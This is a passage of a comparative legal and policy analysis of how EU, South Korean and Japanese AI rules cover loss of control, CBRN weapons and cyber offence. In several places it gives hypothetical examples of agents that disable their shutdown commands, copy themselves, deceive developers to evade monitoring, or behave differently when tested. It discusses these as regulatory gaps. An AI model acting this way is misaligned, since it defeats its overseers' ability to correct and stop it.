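| Illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |
| Privacy | Signatories may consider it | Signatories must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |

The three dangers were on the list throughout, but the drafters changed how these were defined and which other risks had the same status.

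### The dispute over fundamental rights

Some critics had objected to the list from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that the first draft neglected proven risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT 2024). The evidence on discrimination was stronger than the evidence on those safety risks at the time. CDT's description has fit loss of control less well since July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned action during its tests, though these results don't prove that a catastrophic loss of control is likely.

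After the third draft, this complaint grew into a campaign. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 objected that assessing rights risks had become optional. Developers would choose which of these risks to examine, and outside assessors would check only those. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, also complained that the drafters had downgraded fundamental rights.

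Besides calls to lengthen the list, the drafters faced pressure from industry to shorten it. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, welcomed parts of the third draft in its comment *EU AI Act* (2025). But it objected that the drafters had enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency requirements, a combination it found worrying for smaller actors.

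They gave several reasons for the change. According to 5Rights Foundation, one was that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Their objection is fair, because if the law sets a duty, companies' failure to meet it is a poor reason to leave it out of the guidance.

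Another reason given was that other laws deal with rights risks better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that these laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that only sells access to a model is not covered. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only if a product falls into a high-risk category, and a company that builds such a product can do little about bias that comes from another company's model.

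CDT showed that the other laws leave gaps, but the drafters' argument still helps explain why weapons and loss of control came first. An employer that uses a hiring tool has its own legal reasons to check it for discrimination. Nobody further down the supply chain has much reason to check whether the same model could help make a nerve agent, so if the developer does not test for it, probably no one will.

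The deepest disagreement was over how to read the Act. The drafters took Article 3(65) to mean that a risk must arise from capabilities specific to the most advanced models to count as systemic. Discrimination does not obviously qualify, since much simpler models also discriminate. The critics answered that the definition also mentions reach, and that a biased model is dangerous when millions of people use it. Members of the European Parliament and others who had negotiated the Act supported the critics, and wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express concern.

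On the wording alone, the drafters have the better case. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and reach is only one way for such a risk to have a significant impact. The negotiators' letter cannot change the text they adopted. The critics' best argument is Recital 110, which lists discrimination and privacy alongside CBRN weapons. Anyone who relies on the recital to show that weapons are a systemic risk should explain why it does not show the same for discrimination. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it. This suggests that some forms of discrimination grow with capability, although that does not quite make them specific to it.

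The final text was a partial concession. Signatories now have to draw on discrimination, privacy and abusive imagery when they compile their own list of possible risks, a firmer requirement than "potential consideration". But they can still conclude that such a risk is not systemic, which they cannot do for the four specified risks.

The drafters kept their reading of the Act. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also urged the Commission to state officially that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

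That reading could also weaken the general wording for the three dangers. What only the best models can do this year, cheap models may do in two years. A developer that had not signed the Code might then argue that help with a particular step in making a weapon was no longer specific to the most advanced models, and so was no longer a systemic risk. A signatory would find this harder to argue because the Code's list names CBRN, so the list matters more if the EU reads "systemic risk" narrowly.

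### The list since July 2025

The Code's list has gained more official standing since publication, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to the Commission, signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to settle what "significantly" or "large-scale" means.

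In September 2026 the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 text and didn't mention a revised list. The Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027. The AI Office may also propose updates if technology or the risks change. The drafters had asked for a regular schedule like this, and for emergency updates in very rare cases.

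The AI Office can also draw attention to a danger without changing the list of named risks. When signatories compile their own list of possible risks, they must take into account relevant information from the Office and from its scientific panel of independent experts. If the Office warned about AI-designed explosives, for example, signatories would have to consider them but could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

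ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), dated 25 June, concerns "systemic cyber risks" from frontier AI models. It does not amend the Code, so the list of four risks is unchanged. The board monitors the stability of the EU's financial system and issued the warning under the rules for that task, not under the AI Act. The warning may still be useful evidence for a developer assessing cyber offence.

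## South Korea: what the Act, the decree and the draft notice say

South Korea's binding rules do not name loss of control, CBRN weapons or cyber offence as risks that developers must assess. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires developers of very large systems to manage "risk", which a draft ministerial notice defines in terms of life, physical safety and fundamental rights. All three dangers are therefore covered only by general wording, which covers weapons and cyberattacks much more clearly than a model that escapes control.

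### The Article 32 duty and its three conditions

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT, 2026) titles Article 32 "Obligation to ensure AI safety" in an English table of contents for the Act. An AI business must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to "AI-related safety incidents", and submit the results to the minister. Operators of high-impact AI have a weaker duty to "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights.

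The duty applies only to a system that meets all three of the Enforcement Decree's conditions: it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, it uses state-of-the-art (최첨단) technology, and it could have a broad and serious (광범위하고 중대한) impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The first condition can be checked by arithmetic, but the other two require judgement. The figure in the first condition is a running total of operations, although *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes it as operations per second.

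The Korean phrase in the third condition is 생명, 신체의 안전 및 기본권. 신체 means "body", so the phrase refers to bodily safety, not safety in general. English translations don't always make this clear. CSET translates a similar phrase in the Act's definition of high-impact AI as "human life, safety, or fundamental rights" in one sentence and "human life, physical safety, and basic human rights" in another. 및 means "and", but a developer could hardly argue that a system must threaten all three interests separately, since a threat to life is already a threat to a fundamental right.

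A more serious problem is that the developer has to judge whether its system could do broad and serious harm before the law requires it to look for risks. A company that has never tested its model for help with nerve agents might sincerely conclude that the third condition does not apply and that it therefore has no duty to test. The EU largely avoids this problem by presuming systemic risk from computing power alone.

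The government has amended the decree since January 2026, apparently without changing the Article 32 conditions. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary of changes planned for 21 July, covers public procurement, subsidies, start-up funding and research institutes, but lists no change to those conditions.

### "Risk" and "safety incident" in the draft Notice

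Article 32 leaves the details of compliance to a ministerial notice. MSIT's draft of this notice defines "risk" for the purposes of the duty, which neither the Act nor the decree does. The draft's wording is known from *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), comments sent to the ministry on 24 August by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

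According to BSA, Article 2(1) defines risk (위험) as the possibility that people's life, physical safety or fundamental rights will be infringed at any point in the AI life cycle, together with the severity of the potential harm. The Korean text uses 또는 ("or") where the decree uses "and", and it does not include the words "broad and serious". A developer whose system meets the decree's conditions therefore has to consider smaller harms as well.

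In BSA's paraphrase, Article 2(4) defines an AI-related safety incident as a case where a failure of the AI "or the like" (장애 등) causes a risk to materialise or causes serious harm to public safety. The definition of risk does not mention public safety, so a developer might have to report a kind of event that the Notice never clearly required it to assess beforehand.

An earlier draft, which MSIT published on 17 September 2025, was different. Bae, Kim & Lee's *PUBLICATION OF DRAFT PUBLIC NOTICES AND GUIDELINES UNDER THE FRAMEWORK ACT* (2025) summarises its definition of risk as a possible breach of fundamental rights or danger to public safety from using an AI system, but only in cases that are technically foreseeable. Some of the differences may come from the law firm's summary, but three of them would matter for the dangers:

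- The newer draft covers the whole life cycle, so it more easily includes an agent that escapes during internal testing, before the company has any users.
- It drops the limit to foreseeable cases. Under the earlier text, a developer surprised by a model that hid its abilities from testers could have argued that nobody could have foreseen this.
- It replaces public safety with life and physical safety. This makes help with weapons easier to recognise as a risk, but weakens the case for including an attack that blacks out a city for an hour without injuring anyone.

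The Notice was probably still a draft in early December 2026. 김's 14 November article on South Korea's safety duty relied on the Act and the decree and mentioned no notice, though a short news article might leave out a ministerial notice.

BSA also discusses only a few of the draft's articles. Another article could list dangers, but this seems unlikely, because BSA's main complaint about the definitions is that they are not specific enough, and it would probably have mentioned a list of named risks.

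### How far the general wording reaches

Help with CBRN weapons is the easiest case. If a model can coach an untrained person through making a nerve agent, people could lose their lives. The definition of risk does not require the AI to cause the harm by itself, so a developer cannot exclude the danger because a criminal would release the agent. But the definition does not specify how much help counts. The EU Code refers to "significantly" lowering barriers, which is vague but at least makes the developer compare its model with some baseline. A Korean developer has to decide for itself whether a model creates a "risk" by repeating a textbook page.

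The definition of an incident fits weapons risks less well. A model that gives an attacker correct instructions has not malfunctioned, so a strict reading of "failure" would exclude the resulting attack. The ministry could reasonably argue that the model's safeguards failed, or that 등 ("or the like") includes misuse, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could cite the strict reading.

How far the definition covers cyber offence depends largely on the meaning of "fundamental rights". An attack on a hospital can endanger patients' lives, but most cybercrime threatens money or data. BSA points out that the rights in South Korea's constitution include privacy and property, so the definition arguably covers a model that helps criminals steal medical records or empty bank accounts. It could even cover the million crude phishing emails that a strict reading of the EU Code would exclude.

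The Act's definition of high-impact AI refers to effects on fundamental rights and lists hiring and loan decisions, which private companies routinely make. This weakens an objection a developer might raise, that constitutional rights mainly restrain the state and that a thief commits a crime without infringing one.

Loss of control is the hardest of the three to fit under the general wording, because that wording concerns harm to people, and losing control of a model is not in itself such a harm. Suppose an agent disables its own shutdown command and goes on harmlessly sorting invoices. The EU Code treats the loss of the ability to shut it down as central, whereas the Korean draft requires the developer to ask whose life, body or rights the agent might affect.

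Whether an agent's resistance to shutdown poses a risk depends on what the agent can access. If it can make payments or change settings in a power station, its resistance clearly creates a possibility of harm. If it runs on an isolated computer, a developer could say that the possibility is close to zero. The ministry's best reply would be that "risk" covers the whole life cycle, so a developer should consider what a similar agent would do once customers connect it to their systems. This is a good argument for testing, but it requires a developer to make several inferences, the first of which isn't suggested by anything in the wording.

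Two other cases are even less clear. If further training no longer changes a model's behaviour, its engineers have lost the ability to modify it, although no particular person is in danger. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its developer has reason to doubt every other safety result. Both are warning signs, but under the Korean texts they matter only as evidence that some other harm might follow.

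Officials could cite the Seoul Ministerial Statement's wording on evading human oversight to support a broad reading of the Act. But the Act has no equivalent of the EU's Recital 110 to connect its general words to the three dangers.

### The entries on nuclear plants and national defence

The Act's high-impact uses include the "safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities", in CSET's translation. This concerns AI that helps run a plant, such as software that monitors the temperature of a reactor's coolant. A chatbot that explains how to build a radiological weapon would fall outside this use because it doesn't manage or operate nuclear materials or facilities.

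The entry also cites a law on the physical protection of nuclear facilities, a subject that includes theft and sabotage, but only for its definitions of which materials and facilities count. High-impact uses come under Articles 33 to 35 of the Act, which are separate from the Article 32 duty. Lee notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules. A frontier model installed in a nuclear plant might, but the plant entry would still not require anyone to test whether the model could help with weapons.

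Article 4 excludes AI that is developed and used only for defence or national security. The exclusion depends on what the AI is for, not on the kind of harm it might do. A commercial model therefore remains within the Act even if a terrorist misuses it to make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, although both are national security matters.

The exclusion creates a gap for loss of control. If the armed forces built an agent for their own use and could no longer shut it down, Article 32 would not apply. The planned legislation on defence and security could close this gap.

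### BSA's proposal to define risk by concrete harm

BSA argues that a company cannot tell from the draft Notice which events it must report. It asks whether an infringement of the "body" requires physical injury and, if so, how serious. It adds that the constitution protects so many rights, including free choice of occupation, that almost any error might infringe one. Companies could end up reporting inaccurate AI answers, and officials would have to find the real emergencies among trivial reports. Companies would also have little time to decide, because a first report is due within 24 hours.

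BSA also argues that if every risk that materialises becomes a reportable incident, however minor, a company has a reason to assess fewer risks. This criticism is fair, and it applies with some force to loss of control, because a developer that looks hard for agents ignoring instructions will find more of them than one that does not.

BSA proposes defining both "risk" and "AI-related safety incident" by concrete harms that meet a high severity threshold, such as death, serious physical injury or major property damage. The table applies the current draft and BSA's proposal to some difficult events. The first two "yes, if" entries are conditional because it is unclear whether a model helping a criminal counts as a "failure or the like".

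| Event | Incident under the draft Notice? | Incident under BSA's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a nerve agent, but the police seize it before use | Probably not | No |
| The nerve agent kills people | Yes, if misuse counts as a failure | Yes, if misuse counts as a failure |
| Criminals use a model to steal a million medical records | Yes, if misuse counts, because of the right to privacy | Probably not |
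| An escaped agent spends money from a stolen account | Yes, because of the right to property | Only if the loss is large |
| An agent disables its shutdown command and harms nobody | Probably not | No |

The proposal would therefore change little about the draft's coverage of loss-of-control incidents, which is already poor. Its effect on the definition of "risk" matters more, because that definition also determines what a developer must assess and mitigate. Most of BSA's arguments are about excessive reporting, which MSIT could prevent by raising the threshold for incidents alone. Those arguments are not reasons for a developer to assess fewer risks before release.

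The effect would depend on how "risk" was defined. If it meant the possibility of death, serious injury or major property damage, help with weapons would clearly still count, as would the worst cyberattacks. An agent that resists shutdown would count only if the developer could connect it to one of those harms. BSA presumably does not mean that such harm must already have occurred, because the duty to assess risks in advance would then make no sense.

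The foreign laws BSA cites in support of its proposal are broader than the proposal itself. BSA says the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights law and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's frontier AI law covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. MSIT could copy this deception provision to meet BSA's demand for a specific definition and cover loss of control far better than the present draft.

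Two of BSA's other requests would also affect how the duty covers these risks. One is to state that the Article 32 duty applies to AI models and not to AI systems, the products that companies build from models. This makes sense for weapons knowledge, which a model acquires in training, but less sense for loss of control, which depends partly on the surrounding system, including the agent's permissions, its internet access and whether an operator can stop it.

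The other request concerns companies that modify another developer's model. The draft counts fine-tuning (further training on selected data) towards the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another company added 2 × 10^25, the total would pass 10^26 and the second company would take on the whole duty. BSA objects that the second company has no access to the original training data or test results, and wants it to answer only for risks from its own changes.

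The objection is reasonable, but the remedy would leave a gap. The original developer has no Article 32 duty because its model is below the threshold, and the second company would not have to examine what the model had already learned. Neither company would have to check whether, for example, the original training had taught the model how to culture a dangerous germ.

### Civil-society criticism and the reform group

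Civil-society groups, by contrast, criticised the rules as too weak. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025), a report from the newspaper Hankyung, describes their complaint that the draft decree left regulation "virtually non-existent". They objected to the short list of high-impact uses and to the lack of duties on hospitals, employers and banks that use AI. One example was a steel company's robotic patrol dogs, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, pointed out that the Act prohibits no AI systems.

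These criticisms mostly concern how organisations use AI on people. A longer list of high-impact uses would help the steelworkers but would not require anyone to test whether a model helps with weapons. In the 2026 article, Lee reports a complaint that is closer to the three dangers. Critics say the rules focus on assessments, documents and reports, with little regard for whether the resulting system is safe. A developer could submit complete documents about bias and privacy without discussing an agent that resists shutdown, and the rules' general wording would make the omission hard to spot.

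MSIT has accepted that the Act may need changes. In March 2026 it launched a reform group with academics, industry associations and civil-society organisations. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether computing power is still the right test, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and who should bear it. BSA asked MSIT to postpone the Notice until the group finishes, so that companies do not build procedures for rules that soon change. Postponement would leave developers with a binding duty to manage "risk" but no binding definition of the word in the meantime.

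By September the work had moved on to drafting articles, according to ZDNet Korea, and new topics under review included AI agents and physical AI, such as robots. Rules on agents could bring loss of control into the Act if they cover shutdown and oversight rather than mainly liability and labels.

Members of the National Assembly have introduced amendment bills without waiting for the group. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counts nine introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Hyun and colleagues, would require businesses to limit an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security and malfunction risks of connecting it to outside systems. This is a practical control measure, although the summary does not mention loss of control.

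Another bill, from Kim Seong-won and colleagues, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks adequate safety management and cyber-threat response for such models. They understate what Article 32 already requires, but they evidently do not trust the general wording to deal with cyberattacks. If the bill passed, a developer might cite it as evidence that the original Act had not covered cyberattacks.

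## South Korea: what the guidelines and the safety institute add

South Korea's guidance to developers mentions loss of control only as an example of an incident to respond to, not as a risk to look for beforehand. MSIT issued the guidance on 22 January 2026, the day the AI Basic Act took effect. The country's AI safety institute (the Korean AISI) has terms for all three dangers, but they are not binding.

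### What MSIT asks developers to look for

MSIT's safety assurance guidelines explain how a developer can carry out the Article 32 duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026) describes them as a reference that MSIT may revise when the law, the technology or the risks change. The guidelines concern "reasonably foreseeable" risks, a limit that does not appear in BSA's account of the ministry's later draft Notice. A developer that relied on the guidelines alone might look for a narrower range of risks than the Notice would require.

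*A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis of the decree and the guidelines by the lawyer Eichen, says a developer should use research, red-teaming and records of past incidents to look for five kinds of problem: bias, errors, "security vulnerabilities", "systemic risks" and "potential for misuse". This list doesn't name any of the three dangers, so a developer has to work out where each one belongs.

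Weapons and cyber offence fit best under "potential for misuse", which covers a person who wants help making a nerve agent and a criminal who wants code to break into a hospital's computers. It also covers students who cheat on essays and shops that post fake reviews, so a developer could write several pages about cheating and fake reviews without testing for anything worse. "Security vulnerabilities" probably refers to weaknesses in the AI system itself rather than to its use in cyber offence.

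Loss of control does not clearly fit any of the five. An agent copying itself to a rented machine is an "error" only if the developer counts all unintended behaviour as error, but most engineers would use the word for a wrong answer or a crash.

"Systemic risks" could cover all three dangers if MSIT uses the term in the EU's sense, but not if it means the effects of widespread AI use. The Korean AISI knows the EU list, because its researchers translated the Code. But a footnote in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues, explains systemic risk as structural risk that arises from accumulation or interaction rather than a single accident. On that reading, a nerve-agent attack would not be systemic because it is a single event, even though CBRN is one of the EU's four specified risks.

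MSIT may have had the EU meaning in mind. Bae, Kim & Lee reported in September 2025 that the draft guidelines referred to EU and US standards, to help companies comply with similar rules in different countries. The EU had published its Code two months earlier. If the final guidelines kept those references, a developer could reasonably use the EU list to interpret the Korean headings, but Eichen's account mentions no requirement to do so.

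Eichen's account is an English summary that may leave out examples in the Korean guidelines, so it does not establish that MSIT never mentions CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The English phrase "loss of control" could translate 통제 상실 (loss of control), 통제력 상실 (loss of the power to control) or another term in MSIT's text.

### How a developer ranks the risks it finds

Once a developer has identified a risk, it must analyse the risk's severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability, among other factors. According to Eichen, people from several disciplines should do this analysis, independently of the development, business and marketing teams. They should update the assessment every quarter. The developer then ranks the risks by severity and likelihood, chooses a mitigation for each, and repeats the assessment to check that the mitigation worked.

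These factors can conflict when a disaster is rare. Suppose a model gives slightly biased hiring advice every day and also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 50,000 people. The bias scores higher on likelihood and frequency, but the attack scores far higher on severity, and its expected toll is five deaths a year. Eichen describes no formula for combining the factors, so two developers could rank the same two risks in opposite orders. In the EU, a signatory to the Code must assess the weapons risk regardless of how it ranks.

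Manageability is the factor most directly related to loss of control. If engineers cannot reliably stop an agent, every risk it poses becomes harder to manage. A careful assessor would therefore give a badly controlled agent a worse score on every risk already on the list, but on no others.

A company that builds on someone else's model can also take on the duty if it changes the model substantially. Eichen's examples include connecting the model to a high-impact AI system and changing its deployment environment in a way that expands its use. This matters for loss of control because an agent that could only draft emails might become much more dangerous once a customer lets it make payments, and the customer is the one who knows about the change. If officials treat new permissions as an expansion of use, the rule would at least partly address the concern that a duty on models alone would miss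 the permissions and connections around them.

### Loss of control as an example of an incident

The guidelines also cover safety incidents, which Eichen describes as events with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. The examples include "major system malfunctions or loss of control". This puts loss of control at "named in guidance to developers" on the five-step scale, the highest degree that any of the three dangers reaches in the Korean texts. The ministry's guidance names loss of control more clearly than the other two dangers, although it fits the Act's general wording least well.

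The phrase gives developers little guidance on what to test, though. MSIT's example omits the causes that the EU Code lists, such as deception or resistance to goal modification. Next to "major system malfunctions", it could mean a machine that stops responding to its controls, such as a delivery robot that rolls into traffic. A developer that read it this way would test the robot's emergency brakes but might never test whether an agent behaves differently when testers are watching.

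The example is also in tension with the definition, because the agent that disables its shutdown command and goes on sorting invoices is out of control but has no significant impact on anyone. But under the guidelines, developers should also monitor for early warning indicators. A disabled shutdown command is an obvious one, so a developer could record and investigate it without deciding whether it was already an incident.

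Another of the examples, "harmful or illegal outputs", would include correct instructions for making a nerve agent, even though the model has not malfunctioned. The draft Notice's definition of an incident fits misuse poorly, but this example suggests that the ministry meant to include misuse. A developer would therefore find it harder to justify leaving it out.

The clearest Korean wording about stopping an AI system concerns high-impact AI, such as systems used in hospitals or for hiring. Developers of these systems must build in emergency stops, and companies that use them must keep the ability to pause, restart or disable them. A general-purpose coding agent outside the high-impact areas would not be covered, however capable it was. The requirements also barely address models that resist being stopped. A developer could install an emergency stop, show that it works under normal conditions,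 and never test whether an agent would disable it to finish a task.

### How the Korean AISI sorts risks

The Korean AISI opened in November 2024. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides its legal basis and gives it the tasks of defining and analysing AI safety risks, studying how to evaluate them, and supporting work on the safety of AI systems under Article 32. The institute cannot use Article 12 to add to what developers must assess, but it is responsible for helping developers who ask what "risk" means in practice.

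Its director, Kim Myung-joo (김명주), set out three categories in a 2025 presentation. They are risks from defective AI (불량), risks from abuse of AI (악용) and social or systemic risks. They match the malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks of the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, which Kim summarised on the next slide. The slide names all three dangers:

| Danger | Korean wording on the slide | Category |
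|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 통제 상실 ("loss of control") | Malfunctions |
| CBRN weapons | 대량살상무기 정보 CBRN ("information on weapons of mass destruction, CBRN") | Malicious use |
| Cyber offence | 사이버 침해 ("cyber intrusion") | Malicious use |

Systemic risks, in this scheme, are effects on the labour market, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and include none of the three dangers. A developer that followed the institute's usage would look for weapons and cyberattacks under "misuse" in MSIT's guidelines and would take "systemic risks" to mean issues such as jobs and competition. A developer used to EU terms would look for weapons and cyberattacks under "systemic risks" instead.

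The Korean wording for weapons is narrower than uplift, because "information" suggests a recipe, while uplift also includes help with troubleshooting. Another of Kim's slides, which translates a list of generative AI risks from the US standards agency NIST, comes closer to describing uplift. The first item on the list is CBRN "information or capabilities", including easier design of weapons and synthesis of dangerous materials. The list also covers models that help find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, but none of its twelve items is for loss of control. The nearest one concerns people who rely on AI too much or treat it as human.

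Sorting risks by cause works less well when one danger can have two causes. If a chemist releases a toxic gas after following a model's bad advice, the cause is a malfunction rather than malicious use. Conversely, loss of control can result from malicious use if a person deliberately tells an agent to copy itself across the internet and ignore later orders. If a company assigns "malfunctions" to its reliability engineers and "malicious use" to its security team, neither team may test for these cases.

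The institute's own "Korean-style AI risk map" deals with this better. It divides causes into people acting normally, people acting maliciously, AI used as a tool and AI acting autonomously. An agent that breaks into a website on its own initiative would come under the last category, while one sent by a criminal would involve a malicious person and a tool. The map also gives the stage of development at which a risk arises and the ministry responsible for it. It includes the term controllability (제어성), but Kim's one-page diagram doesn't define it.

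Korean researchers also use other terms for loss of control. In *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석*, a study for the Software Policy & Research Institute, 노재원 and colleagues warn that future frontier models may become 제어 불가 (impossible to control). They treat this as a potential risk, unlike malicious use and malfunction, which were already causing harm. A search of Korean policy texts for only 통제 상실 (loss of control) would miss this passage.

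### What the institute has tested

One of Kim's slides shows a benchmark for cyber offence, which the institute presents as an example of its international cooperation. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Its stated aim is to assess problem-solving ability and the risk of exploitation. The slide does not include scores, the number of exercises or a list of models.

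Even with scores, such a benchmark would answer only part of the question. If a model captured 30 of 40 flags, that would show it could exploit many weaknesses in practice systems, but not whether the model could get past a real hospital's defenders or how much more a criminal could do with it than with existing tools. The result also would not show what an agent tends to do without instructions, which matters for loss of control.

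The lack of published numbers is weak evidence about how much the institute tests. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, Kim said in January 2025 that the institute would not disclose evaluation results externally. Kim added that institutions used different criteria and tools and that international standardisation was an important future task. A flow chart in the later presentation shows some material as public and some as not, and shows the institute recommending safety improvements. A company that receives such a recommendation learns what worries the institute, but other developers may have to guess, which is a real problem when the legal wording is so general.

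### The security guidance, the action plan and the ethics principles

According to Morrison Foerster's *South Korea*, MSIT published separate AI security guidance on 10 December 2025. Experts from industry, universities and research institutes helped write it for model developers, service providers and users. MLex's *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* says it focuses on cyberthreats, which could mean only attacks on AI systems or also attacks that use them. The first is more likely, because "AI security" usually means protecting AI systems. If the guidance also tells developers to check whether a model could carry out attacks, cyber offence should be classed as "named in guidance to developers".

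On 7 July 2026, MSIT and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published a companion guide on security red-teaming. It defines targets for testers in four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). The word "targets" again suggests tests of how well an AI system withstands attack. Testing a model's own ability to attack would be a different exercise, though developers could use some of the same skills.

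The national AI action plan for 2026–2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), sets out work for the government. The National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT issued it in February 2026, with the vision of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, regulatory innovation, defence and a "global AI initiative". No area's title mentions safety or any of the three dangers, but the titles are too broad to show what officials plan under each. Even an entry on preparing ministries for AI-assisted biological attacks would be a task for government, and would show developers where public money might go without specifying what they should test.

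The ethics principles of 21 August 2026 are a joint text of several ministries and are meant for everyone who develops or uses AI. The preface to *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) groups its concerns by scale:

- For individuals, it mentions excessive dependence on AI and weaker human autonomy.
- For society, it mentions fair payment for data and creative works, changes to jobs, and disinformation that threatens democratic decisions.
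- For humanity, it mentions the burden on resources and the environment, and effects on future generations.

The first item resembles "passive" loss of control, which does not count as loss of control on the five-step scale. Weapons or an uncontrollable model would fit most naturally in the group for humanity, but the ministries used that group for the environment. The preface names none of the three dangers. A later principle could still name them, and that would count as guidance to developers, because they are among the text's readers.

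The table gives the place of each text on the scale. "Open" means that the published descriptions leave more than one degree possible.

| Text | Loss of control | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance guidelines | Named in guidance, as an incident | At least general wording ("misuse") | At least general wording ("misuse") |
| Korean AISI presentation | Named as a task for government | Named as a task for government | Named as a task for government |
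| AI security guidance | Open | Open | Open; named in guidance if it covers attacks that use a model |
| Action plan | Task for government at most | Task for government at most | Task for government at most |
| Ethics principles | Not named in the preface | Not named in the preface | Not named in the preface |

The presentation is assigned its degree because Kim describes dangers that a public body is responsible for studying, and Kim gives developers no advice about them.

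### When the institute and the law use different words

A developer in South Korea has to translate between the safety institute's terms and those of the draft Notice. The institute's researchers would recognise "loss of control" as a risk in itself. But if a company finds its agent evading a monitoring program, it must connect that finding to a possible harm to people before the finding fits the draft Notice's definition.

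The Act has broader wording that could cover cyber offence. Article 12 defines AI safety as a state in which people's "life, body, property and the like" are protected from AI risks and society's basis for trusting AI is maintained. The draft Notice's definition of risk doesn't mention property and can cover it only through fundamental rights. A ministry official who wanted Article 32 to cover online theft could point out that its English title is "Obligation to ensure AI safety" and that Article 12 includes protection of property in AI safety. A developer could reply that Article 12 describes the work of an institute and that the decree sets narrower terms for companies. The official has the better argument about the Act's purpose, but the developer is right that the narrower terms are the ones written for companies.

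유재흥, 노재원 and 조지연, the last two from the Korean AISI, wrote in *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* that AI safety was ambiguous as an object of policy. People used the term alongside trustworthiness, ethics, robustness and responsible AI, and it was unclear whether it covered only technical matters or also a company's wider responsibilities. A developer that answers a duty on "safety" with a document about ethics and bias may be using one of these meanings in good faith.

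The institute's vocabulary could still count against such a developer. The guidelines cover reasonably foreseeable risks, and a developer would struggle to call a danger unforeseeable when the director of the government's own safety institute has listed it publicly on a conference slide. Although the slide is not a legal notice and a foreign company might never see it, it summarises an international report that every frontier developer can be expected to know, so not having seen the slide would be a weak excuse.

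Official decisions could eventually settle which terms count, but they may be slow. According to the US International Trade Administration, MSIT is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from the start of 2026, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Until a case or a final Notice clarifies the wording, a developer that tests only for what the law names can leave out all three dangers without an official telling it that it has misread its duty.

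## Japan: what the AI Act and the two Basic Plans say

Japan's AI Act names none of the three dangers. The government has since named two of them in its AI Basic Plans, cyberattacks in December 2025 and "CBRNE terrorism" in July 2026. It assigns both to ministries and the police and does not require developers to assess them. Neither plan names loss of control, although several phrases in the July plan come close to doing so.

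### Crime, leaks and copyright in the AI Act

The Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) exists to promote AI, and most of its articles concern what the state should do. Its main list of harms is in Article 3, on basic principles. Article 3 says that developing or using AI for improper purposes or by improper methods could encourage criminal use, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The list ends with a general phrase about other harm to people's peaceful lives, rights and interests.

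The general wording "criminal use" covers both CBRN weapons and cyber offence. It fits loss of control less well, because the legislators had in mind someone with an improper purpose or method, and the engineers of an agent that copies itself to a rented machine may have had neither. An official could argue that training an agent without adequate controls is itself an improper method, which is a reasonable but not obvious reading.

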